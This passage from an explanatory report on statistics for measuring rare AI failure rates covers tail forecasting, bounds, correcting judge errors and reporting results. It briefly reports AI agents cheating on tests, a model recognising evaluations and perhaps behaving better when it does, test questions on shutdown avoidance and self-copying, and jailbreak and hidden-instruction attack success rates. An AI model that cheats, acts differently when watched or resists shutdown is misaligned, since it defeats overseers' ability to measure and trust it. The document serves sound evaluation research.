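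In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one prewritten harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, rather than the chance of any harmful answer. A single run of the model gives that probability exactly, but a model could give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test, they sampled 100 to 500 real answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for key words. The average error fell to 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5, but this test covered only 10,000 requests and probabilities high enough to measure by repeated sampling.

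The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The requests varied only in the standing instructions given to the model. On average, its forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

The forecast assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the sample, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. It also assumes that the ten most dangerous requests in the sample show how the rest of the tail behaves. Suppose one request in 50,000 uses a trick that always works. A sample of 1,000 has a 2% chance of including the trick, but 90,000 later requests have an 83% chance. If the sample doesn't include it, the fitted line won't account for it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many requests as they had sampled.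 They expect the method to extend to billions of requests but haven't tested it at that scale, and they leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with fewer assumptions, using their 7,725 rewritten requests. They put a random 30% in an evaluation set and used it to predict the rest. If F is the share of evaluation requests whose probability of harm is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is:

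1 − Fⁿ

For example, if 10 of about 2,300 evaluation requests exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new requests exceeds it is 35%. The forecasts closely matched the results on the other 70%.

This test was easier than forecasting entirely new requests, because the random split almost always put some rewrites of the same original in both sets. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests. A harder test would keep all the rewrites of some requests out of the evaluation set. The formula also can't forecast a danger greater than any in the sample. If no evaluation request exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new requests.

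### Guaranteed lower bounds

Some methods give a bound that is certain, not just likely. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* treats all possible answers to one request as a tree that branches at every token. Its algorithm uses the model's internal activity to explore the branches most likely to turn harmful, then adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Unexplored branches can only add to this total, so the true probability of harm is at least that high. The bound holds even if the search is poorly guided, though a poor search will give a lower one.

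With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the algorithm proved a lower bound of 4 in 10 million on the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would give a harmful answer to one request. Direct sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 5.2%. The bounds differ by a factor of more than 100,000, so the true rate remains very uncertain.

The guarantee also depends on how the evaluator defines harm. In several of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so the bounds are certain only for the appearance of those words, not for harm in a broader sense.

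A lower bound on the failure rate can prove that a system is capable of failing, but showing that it is safe requires an upper bound. To prove from the same tree that the rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator would have to find complete harmless answers whose probabilities add up to more than 99.9%. This is usually impractical because a long answer can take so many forms that each one is extremely unlikely.

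### Does the 1/p rule still apply?

The number of trials still grows as 1/p if the upper bound must hold wherever the failures are. Suppose an evaluator wants to rule out a failure rate of p = 0.1% and divides the inputs into 1,000 regions, each with 0.1% of the target population. The system always fails in one region and never in the others. Under any sampling distribution, at least one region receives 0.1% of the trials or less, because the 1,000 shares add up to 100%. If the failures are in that region, the chance of missing them is at least as high as with random sampling.

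Checking the regions one after another would help only slightly. A 95% chance of finding the failing region would still require 950 trials, compared with 2,995 if each trial picked a region at random. Both numbers grow tenfold if the target rate is ten times lower.

Evaluators can use fewer trials than this rule requires by assuming limits on where failures can occur. The table shows the assumption behind each method and a kind of failure that would violate it.

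| Method | Assumption that pays for the saving | Failure that the method could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Learned sampling distribution (Kim and colleagues) | The failures found early come from the same places as the rest | A second group of failures, spread thinly over other inputs |
| Less safe version of the model (Angell and colleagues) | The altered model fails in the same ways as the original, only more often | Harm that the alteration doesn't make more likely |
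| Splitting (Eshra and colleagues) | Severe failures develop from milder ones | A sudden leak with no warning stage |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | A simple statistical model describes unusual internal activity | Parts of the network that interact only on rare inputs |
| Forecasting from the highest probabilities (Jones and colleagues) | The pattern among the top ten requests continues | A rare trick that the sample doesn't contain |

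In the example where 1% of inputs fail 10% of the time, suppose the evaluator runs 10,000 trials, half in the risky region and half elsewhere, and sees 500 failures in the first half and none in the second. If the evaluator can assume that nothing fails outside the risky region, the upper bound on the overall rate is 0.107%, close to the estimate of 0.1%. Without that assumption, the upper bound rises to 0.18%. A random sample of the same size with the expected ten failures would give a bound of 0.17%, so, as with Neyman allocation, the more precise estimate does not come with a lower bound on the rate than random sampling would give.

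## How do grading errors affect a rare failure rate?

When failures are rare, most of the failures a judge reports can be false alarms, even if it wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable responses. Running more trials does not help, because the same judge grades them. People can remove the false alarms by reviewing every flagged response, but finding the failures the judge missed takes far more work.

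### From the true rate to the reported rate

A judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the judge will on average report a rate of:

R = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the bank's assistant leaks in 0.1% of trials, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows the expected results of 100,000 trials.

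| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable responses | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The judge flags about 1.1% of cases, 11 times the true failure rate, and 92% of those flags are false positives. If the bank fixed every leak, the judge would still flag 1.0% of cases.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where an AI judge helps estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. If 0.1% of views involve such content and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. Missed violations distort the estimate much less. If the judge misses a tenth of them, the estimate falls by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore words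 the judge's instructions to minimise false positives while still catching a required minimum share of violations.

### Correcting the reported rate

Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was designed for medical screening tests:

p = (R − f)/(s − f)

In the example, this gives (1.089% − 1%)/(90% − 1%), or 0.1%. But the result depends heavily on f. Using 0.9% for f would give 0.21%, and using 1.1% would give a negative rate.

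To estimate s and f, the evaluator needs a calibration set, a group of responses that both people and the judge have graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty of both estimates in the confidence interval. If the calibration set contains m₀ acceptable responses and m₁ real failures, the variance of the corrected rate after n trials is approximately:

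[R(1 − R)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

With 1,000 acceptable responses and 100 failures in the calibration set, the bank's corrected rate has a standard error of 0.36 percentage points and a 95% interval from below zero to 0.8%. About 99% of the variance comes from uncertainty about f, so running more trials would barely narrow the interval. Even with unlimited trials, people would have to check about 50,000 acceptable responses to reduce the standard error to half the true rate. If they instead graded 50,000 random trials themselves, without the judge, the standard error would be 14% of the true rate.

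Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge grades 99% of failures and 99% of acceptable responses correctly, the corrected rate is more precise than the same number of human grades only when the true rate is between about 1% and 99%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar condition for testing whether a failure rate is below a threshold. To meet it at a true rate of 0.1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a false positive rate below about 0.07%.

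A judge with no false positives in calibration may still produce too many to measure a rare failure rate. If it flags none of 500 acceptable responses, the upper bound on its false positive rate is still 0.6%. A judge that then flags 0.5% of the bank's trials could be wrong about every one. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 acceptable responses with no false positives.

Some intervals leave out this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a bootstrap that simulates new values of s and f from the observed error rates, then applies the correction to each pair. That study observed both kinds of error, but if the observed false positive rate is zero, every simulated f is zero, and the interval is calculated as if the judge could never produce a false positive. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one correct and one incorrect grade to each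 half of the calibration set.

### Prediction-powered inference near zero

Prediction-powered inference also combines many judge grades with a few human ones. It starts with the failure rate from the judge's grades on all trials, then adds the average of the human grade minus the judge grade on a random sample of those trials. The resulting estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge's grades less weight when they correlate weakly with the human ones.

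Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found PPI++ more stable than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the judge was poor, but the tests measured differences in accuracy between models, not rates near zero. PPI++ helps little at such low rates in the bank's example. Suppose people grade 1,000 random trials and the judge grades 100,000.

| Method | Standard error, true rate 0.1% |
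|---|---|
| Human grades only | 0.10 percentage points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 0.32 percentage points |
| PPI++ with the best possible weight | 0.096 percentage points |

The original method is worse than ignoring the judge, because false positives are ten times as common as real failures and add more noise than information. PPI++ avoids this problem by giving the judge a weight of only about 8%, but it is then almost no better than ignoring the judge.

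There is also a 37% chance that the 1,000 human-graded trials contain no failures. The human grades are then all the same, so PPI++ gives the judge no weight. Like the normal interval, it estimates a rate of zero with a standard error of zero. Feng, Shen and colleagues warn that their method, which also relies on a bell curve, may lose precision when failures are rare. They suggest exact bounds as a future improvement.

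A random sample contains few rare failures, so an evaluator will usually add extra ones to the calibration set to measure the judge's sensitivity. Lee and colleagues show that this biases prediction-powered inference, which assumes that the calibration set resembles the test set. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets.

### Reviewing flags and passes

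Human review is more useful on the flagged responses. In the bank's example, people would review 1,089 responses and confirm 90 leaks, for a rate of 0.090% with an exact 95% interval of 0.072% to 0.111%. The reviewers have to be accurate, because wrongly confirming 1% of the false flags would add about ten false leaks to the count.

The interval covers only failures that the judge can detect. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no analysis of flagged cases alone can put an upper limit on the number of missed ones. Two systems could produce identical flagged responses even if one had no failures among the responses the judge passed and the other had thousands. Someone therefore has to review a sample of the passed responses.

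Suppose people review 300 random passes and find no leaks. Up to 1% of all passes could still be leaks, which would mean the judge missed about 980 and found only 90. Its sensitivity could therefore be as low as 8%. The judge actually missed only ten leaks, and a sample of 300 has just a 3% chance of including any of them. Even to rule out 90 missed leaks, as many as the judge found, people would have to review about 3,200 passes without finding one.

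A judge can miss a substantial share of failures even when almost all the passes in a sample are correct. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of bugs in the software that runs AI models, checked 600 of the records that its initial filter had excluded. Four were real cases, so 99.3% of the exclusions checked were correct. But the filter had excluded thousands of records, so it missed an estimated 45 real cases, compared with 264 found. Its estimated sensitivity was therefore about 85%, with an interval of 70% to 95%.

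The evaluator can also test the judge on known failures to estimate its sensitivity, the share of failures it catches. False positives can only raise the reported rate, so the true rate is at most the reported rate divided by the sensitivity. If the judge flags nothing in 10,000 trials and has caught 90 of 100 known failures, the 97.5% upper bound on the reported rate is 0.037% and the 97.5% lower bound on sensitivity is 82%. Dividing the first by the second bounds the true rate below 0.045% with at least 95% confidence. This works only if the known failures are about as easy to detect as the unknown ones.

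*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check for which such a calculation would not work. The check was used on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. It flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The check responded only to crashes and violations of fixed rules, and the developers had never connected it to the AI judge that scored quality. With a sensitivity of zero, R/s is zero divided by zero, so the true rate cannot be estimated from the reported one.

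### Choosing passes by suspicion

Reviewers can find more missed failures by starting with the most suspicious passes. Suppose a second model ranks the bank's 98,911 passes from most to least suspicious, and eight of the ten missed leaks are in the top 1%. Reviewing those 989 passes would find all eight, while reviewing a random sample of the same size would find 0.1 on average.

Importance sampling can turn such a search into an estimate of the rate. Dobi and colleagues apply it to all content, not just passes. Their sampling probability rises with the number of views and a risk score, with a small minimum so that low-scoring items can also be selected. Across three policy areas, violations were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples based on views alone.

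Relying too heavily on the suspicion score can widen the interval. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, moderate use of the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as with moderate use. The few low-scoring violations that entered the sample then had very large weights. Like other forms of importance sampling, sampling by suspicion score does little to lower an upper bound.

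The score should ideally come from something other than the judge's verdict, because a confidently wrong judge will give a missed failure a low score. The judge's written comments may still be useful. In a later set of 220 ordering conversations, Zhang, Wang and Lei found that the AI judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, although the automated check had passed them all.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

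A judge's error rates depend on its prompt. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (April 2026), Zhang had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same responses with 12 different prompts. The responses came from six models, each answering 400 harmful requests. All the prompts defined harm the same way. Half asked the judge to examine each claim separately, and the other half asked it to assess the response as a whole. Half of each group also described the judge as an expert. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations.

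DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the judge's prompt. Rewording the prompt, while keeping its structure and its description of the judge the same, changed the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. Averaged over the six models, the range was 13.4 points across all prompts and 10.8 points from rewording alone. Much of the change came from requests involving copyright, where it is often debatable whether a response is harmful. The rate for those requests varied by 39.6 points, and the rate for every other category varied by at most 5.4.

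The result for the safest model, MiniMax M2, matters most for rare failures. Its measured failure rate ranged from 0% to 4.2% depending on the grading prompt, so the choice of prompt would have determined whether an evaluator could bound the rate below 1%. Zhang had no human grades to compare with, so the experiment cannot show which prompt was right.

The prompts also affected models differently. Assessing whole responses raised DeepSeek V3's average rate and lowered MiniMax M2's. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that error rates measured on one model apply to another. Fiedler describes a comparison of two models on biology questions in which a Rogan-Gladen correction that assumed shared error rates favoured the less accurate model with high confidence.

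### False successes over repeated attempts

Each additional attempt adds another chance of a false positive from the judge. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly count 39.5% of goals as reached after 50 attempts each, even if no attack worked. For the bank's assistant, with its 0.1% leak rate, the true chance of at least one leak in 50 attempts is 4.9%, but the measured rate would be 42%. Both calculations assume the judge's mistakes are independent. If it makes the same mistake repeatedly on a few goals, fewer goals will be wrongly counted as reached.

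Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each of 50 plain harmful requests 100 times. When they counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, 100% of the requests succeeded at least once. The figure was 50% with an AI judge that used more detailed criteria, and about 42% in an informal manual check. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text.

Repeating the grading can lower published success rates considerably. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, May 2026) found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 set-ups. One attack method fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when the researchers turned off the randomness in the judge's output.

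They conclude that rates based on a single verdict are too high, but the stricter rate, which counts a failure only if the judge flags it every time, can be too low. If a judge flags a real failure 90% of the time and its misses are independent, it will flag that failure ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Turning off the judge's randomness makes its verdicts consistent but not necessarily correct, since it may repeat the same mistake every time.

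Human review works better here too. People can check the first flagged response for each goal. If it is a false alarm, the evaluator should continue with that goal's remaining attempts, because one of them could be a real success.

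## How should evaluators report the result and its uncertainty?

Evaluators should publish enough for a reader to recalculate the failure rate and its upper bound, and to see which attacks the figures cover. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) advises reading a safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. A claim can be much broader than the measurement behind it. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

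### What a reader needs

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Target population, including the weight of each attack class | The same results give different overall rates for different mixes of attacks. |
| How the evaluator produced and chose the wordings | Random draws support a claim about the whole class. Hand-picked wordings don't. |
| Numbers of classes, wordings and repeats | A test of 300 trials could be 300 wordings run once or three wordings run 100 times, which would give far less information about untested wordings. |
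| Number of failures and trials in each class | A rate of 0.3% could mean one failure in 300 trials, with an upper bound of 1.6%, or 30 in 10,000, with an upper bound of 0.41%. |
| The judge's instructions and error rates | When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber real failures, and a judge that misses failures can make an unsafe system look clean. |
| Interval method and confidence level | After one failure in 300 trials, the normal method gives a 95% upper bound of 0.9%, and the exact method gives 1.6%. |
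| Stopping rule | Extending a test after each failure gives an unsafe system extra chances to pass. |
| Search effort, including unsuccessful attempts | A success on the second attempt and one on the 2,000th both prove a weakness, but the second attacker needed far more persistence. |
| The exact system tested | Safeguards and standing instructions can change the rate. |

Yu and colleagues recommend recording the date of access, the model's settings and the random seeds. They also want the exact text of the system prompt and the judge's instructions, because small changes to either can alter the results. They advise calling the result an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", because readers are more likely to apply a probability beyond the test.

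Official guidance overlaps with parts of this list. In its work on statistical models, NIST asks evaluators to make clear how far a score generalizes. The International Network, in its guide, asks them to define in advance what they are measuring.

### A model report

Suppose the evaluator tests the bank's assistant again, this time with six attack classes and 50 wordings per class. All 300 wordings aim to obtain a stranger's balance, and the evaluator runs each one once. The assistant leaks once. The report could look like this:

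| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The version offered to customers, with its usual system prompt and filters |
| Target population | First attempts to obtain a stranger's balance, using wordings from the generator described below, with all six classes equally common |
| Wordings | A language model wrote 400 per class from a written definition. Two reviewers removed any that did not fit, before seeing any results. The evaluator drew 50 per class at random from the rest. |
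| Trials | 6 classes × 50 wordings × 1 run = 300 |
| Failures | One in class 4, none in the other five classes |
| Upper bound, all classes | 1.6% |
| Upper bound, each clean class | 5.8% |
| Upper bound, class 4 | 9.1% |
| Interval method | Exact, one-sided, 95% confidence for each bound separately |
| Grading | Two people read all 300 responses, mixed with 40 known leaks. They caught all 40. |
| Stopping rule | 300 trials, fixed in advance |
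| Retest in class 4 | The wording that leaked did so again in 30 of 100 new trials. Ten other wordings, chosen at random, had no leaks in 100 trials each. |
| Search effort | No adaptive search |

The overall bound is lower than the class bounds because it uses all 300 trials, but it holds only if the six classes are equally common.

All of these bounds assume perfect grading. The grader caught all 40 known leaks but could still miss up to about 9% of leaks, at 97.5% confidence. Allowing for missed leaks raises the overall bound from 1.6% to 2.0%. If the bank wants all six class bounds to hold at once, the Bonferroni correction raises them to 9.1% for the clean classes and 12.9% for class 4.

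A press officer might summarise the test like this:

> The assistant blocked 99.7% of attacks. Five of the six attack classes are fully mitigated.

The first sentence is arithmetically correct, but it omits the number of trials and covers only first attempts. The second is unsupported, because a class with a 2% failure rate would get through 50 trials without a failure 36% of the time. For the same reason, the single leak does not show that class 4 is the weakest. An accurate summary is longer:

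> In 300 first attempts, divided equally among six attack classes, the assistant leaked a balance once. If the classes are equally common, we can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 1.6%. The rate for a single class could be as high as 5.8% in the five classes without a leak and 9.1% in the other. The assistant leaked a balance in 30 of 100 further trials of one wording. We did not test attackers who adapt their wording.

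Reporting class 4 as "2%" would also hide how much its wordings differ, and a reader might assume that every wording works occasionally. In the retest, ten of the 11 wordings never worked and one worked 30% of the time. An attacker who finds that wording and sends it ten times has a 97% chance of getting the balance. The evaluator should publish the range, from 0 to 30 leaks in 100 trials, and say how many wordings had no leaks. The retest results should stay out of the class estimate, since the evaluator retested one of the wordings because it had leaked.

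### Two reporting templates

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for tests that find no failures, which an evaluator completes once for each model and category of harm. Some fields describe the test, including the trial unit, the numbers of trials and failures, and the number of responses per prompt. Others describe the precision of the result, including an exact upper bound and a second bound that allows for related trials. The evaluator also reports how far the result should shift belief, how the test prompts differ from real use, and how well the system resists new kinds of attack.

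One field is for the strongest claim the design supports. In the bank's test, 50 clean trials in a class would reduce the odds of a 1% failure rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur's weakest claim about shifting belief requires a factor of two, which takes 138 clean trials. The evaluator could therefore claim only the upper bound for each clean class.

Kaur writes that laboratories already hold all the data the template needs. That is true of the counts, which cost nothing to publish, but not of every field:

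- The intra-class correlation has to come from other data or an assumed upper limit, because clean trials give no information about it.
- Measuring how often the test exposes an unsafe system would mean building a weakened copy of the bank's assistant and running another 300 trials.
- Measuring the distance from real attacks requires a large collection of them, and Kaur knows of none that is public.

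Maple and colleagues propose a shorter report for attack methods with adjustable settings. Researchers would list every configuration they tried, with its success rate, and give the best rate, the mean and the union rate, which is the share of goals that at least one configuration reached. They would also report the variant sensitivity measure:

(best rate − mean rate) / best rate

A value of 0 means that all configurations worked equally well, and a value near 1 means that the best one did much better than the average one. The search on Mistral-7B had a best rate of 69% and a mean of 39.7%, which gives a value of 0.425.

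Reporting results for every configuration takes little extra work when researchers have already tried many to find the best one, because they only have to publish results they would otherwise discard. Starting from nothing takes more work. One of Maple and colleagues' experiments required 3,600 responses per model, from 100 requests under each of 36 configurations. They left out the leading commercial models because of the cost of access.

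Their measures also work poorly when failures are rare. If the bank's evaluator treated each wording in class 4 as a configuration, the best rate would be 100% and the mean 2%, so the measure would be 0.98, mostly because each wording was run only once. In a class with no failures, the measure would be undefined, because it would divide zero by zero. The union rate for the whole test would be 100%, because all 300 wordings have the same goal and one of them reached it.

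Neither template includes the judge's error rates or the stopping rule. Kaur asks evaluators to choose in advance the difference they want to detect, but that doesn't commit them to a number of trials. Maple and colleagues don't ask for confidence intervals, so a best rate based on ten requests would look as certain as one based on 10,000. Kaur asks for a single figure for consistency across rewordings, which could hide one very effective wording among many that never work.

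For a test like the bank's, the evaluator should start with Kaur's counts and exact bound, then add the results for each wording, as Maple and colleagues suggest, and the two missing items. The fields about shifting belief are worth completing when someone will use the result to decide on a release, because completing them requires that person to state the costs and starting odds behind the decision.

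### What developers and testers publish

Published safety benchmarks usually give too little information to judge how precise their results are. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. 198 of the benchmarks acknowledged uncertainty, but usually only in a disclaimer.

Yu and colleagues examine one benchmark, AIR 2024, in detail. Its makers report a refusal rate of 89% without an interval. They checked their AI judge against human graders and found strong agreement, 0.86 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Many evaluators do less, but a single agreement score doesn't separate false alarms from missed failures, and a reader needs both rates to correct a rare failure rate for the judge's errors.

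Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying benchmark failure rates by a safety factor, as engineers do, to allow for gaps in testing. They treat the benchmark rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use, but a test built from unusually difficult prompts can produce a higher failure rate than ordinary traffic. An evaluator who applies a safety factor should publish the original rate and explain the factor's size.

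Developers' own reports have had similar gaps. In a preliminary review of nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to account for related trials. They date from 2023 to May 2025, and some newer reports contain more detail.

Anthropic's recent system cards are mixed in how well they report results. The September 2026 card gives enough detail for readers to work out that its election-test score reflects a single failure. The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives exact counts for a biology exercise, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Readers can use these counts to calculate an exact 95% interval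 of 54% to 96%.

Anthropic also reports some attack results by number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the February card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates results by type of product and by whether extra safeguards were on. With 200 attempts on a graphical interface, the safeguards cut the success rate from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The upper bound on the success rate would be 1.5% if those attempts were independent. Readers need to know whether they were, because attempts that each built on the last would count as one campaign, and the bound would not apply.

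A low percentage can be just as hard to interpret. Digital Applied (2026) cites a 0.41% success rate from the June card for Claude Fable 5, for adaptive attacks that hide instructions in coding material, with 200 attempts per scenario. If this is a share of all attempts and there were ten scenarios, about eight of 2,000 attempts would have succeeded. Those successes could all come from one scenario or be spread over eight, and a developer would respond differently in each case.

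A report should also say whether the model appeared to recognise the test. According to Anthropic's November card, in 43% of audit transcripts Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the card for offering little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. The effect could be large. If a model recognised 43% of tests and never failed in those, its measured failure rate would be 57% of its rate when it does not suspect a test.

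OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits separately, with the limits of each. Evaluators should not average rates across the three, because fixed test items, ordinary use and deliberate attacks are different populations.

The UK AI Security Institute reports more about its judge, an automated monitor, than most evaluators do. It used the monitor to measure how often AI models cheated in its tests, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on known examples to estimate how many cases it missed. The institute calls its rates lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss some cheating. That label is justified only if few false alarms remain, since false alarms raise the rate. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that the institute's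 July 2026 study included 475 runs for each of five models.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results on 17 benchmarks and clearly defines each rate. For help with chemical or biological weapons, the rate is the chance that a model's safeguards fail within one attempt. For cheating by AI agents, it is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its front page gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, without uncertainty intervals.

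*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. But repeats can't make up for a small number of scenarios. An average of 0.8% could mean that the agent cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Even if an agent never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios, it could still cheat every time in up to 11% of similar ones.

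The order of the best models is therefore uncertain. The gap between 0.8% and 1.1% could come from a difference of 7.5 percentage points in a single scenario. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs, is far too large for a single scenario to explain. A table of results for each scenario would let readers see both facts.

Gray Swan's figures for one of its public contests show how useful raw counts can be. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and got past a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of messages. Only 1,179 participants, about 26%, ever succeeded, averaging 133 successes each. The 2.8% rate alone would not have shown that a minority of participants produced all the successes.

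### Can a report reveal too much?

Concerns about attackers can justify withholding the text of attacks, but they rarely justify withholding the number of trials or failures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Published test items can also enter the training data of later models, which would make a clean result on them mean little. Gray Swan keeps its items private for this reason, but publishes its charts and the data behind them.

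The bank could likewise publish every entry in the model report without including any attacks, but some entries could still help an attacker. If the report named class 4, thieves would know where to start, and they would learn from the retest that an effective wording exists. The bank could fix the weakness before publishing, or identify the classes only by number, as the model report does.

When evaluators withhold details, readers can't check whether the six classes resemble real attacks or whether the 50 wordings in a class are near-copies of one another, so someone outside the bank has to check for them. Anthropic has begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees', and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold private test sets and judge whether a test's design supports the claim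 made from it.

The evaluator can also let outsiders detect later changes to a private test set. Before testing starts, the bank could publish a cryptographic hash of the file of wordings, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An outside reviewer who later sees the file can recalculate the code and confirm that the bank did not remove any wordings after seeing which ones worked.
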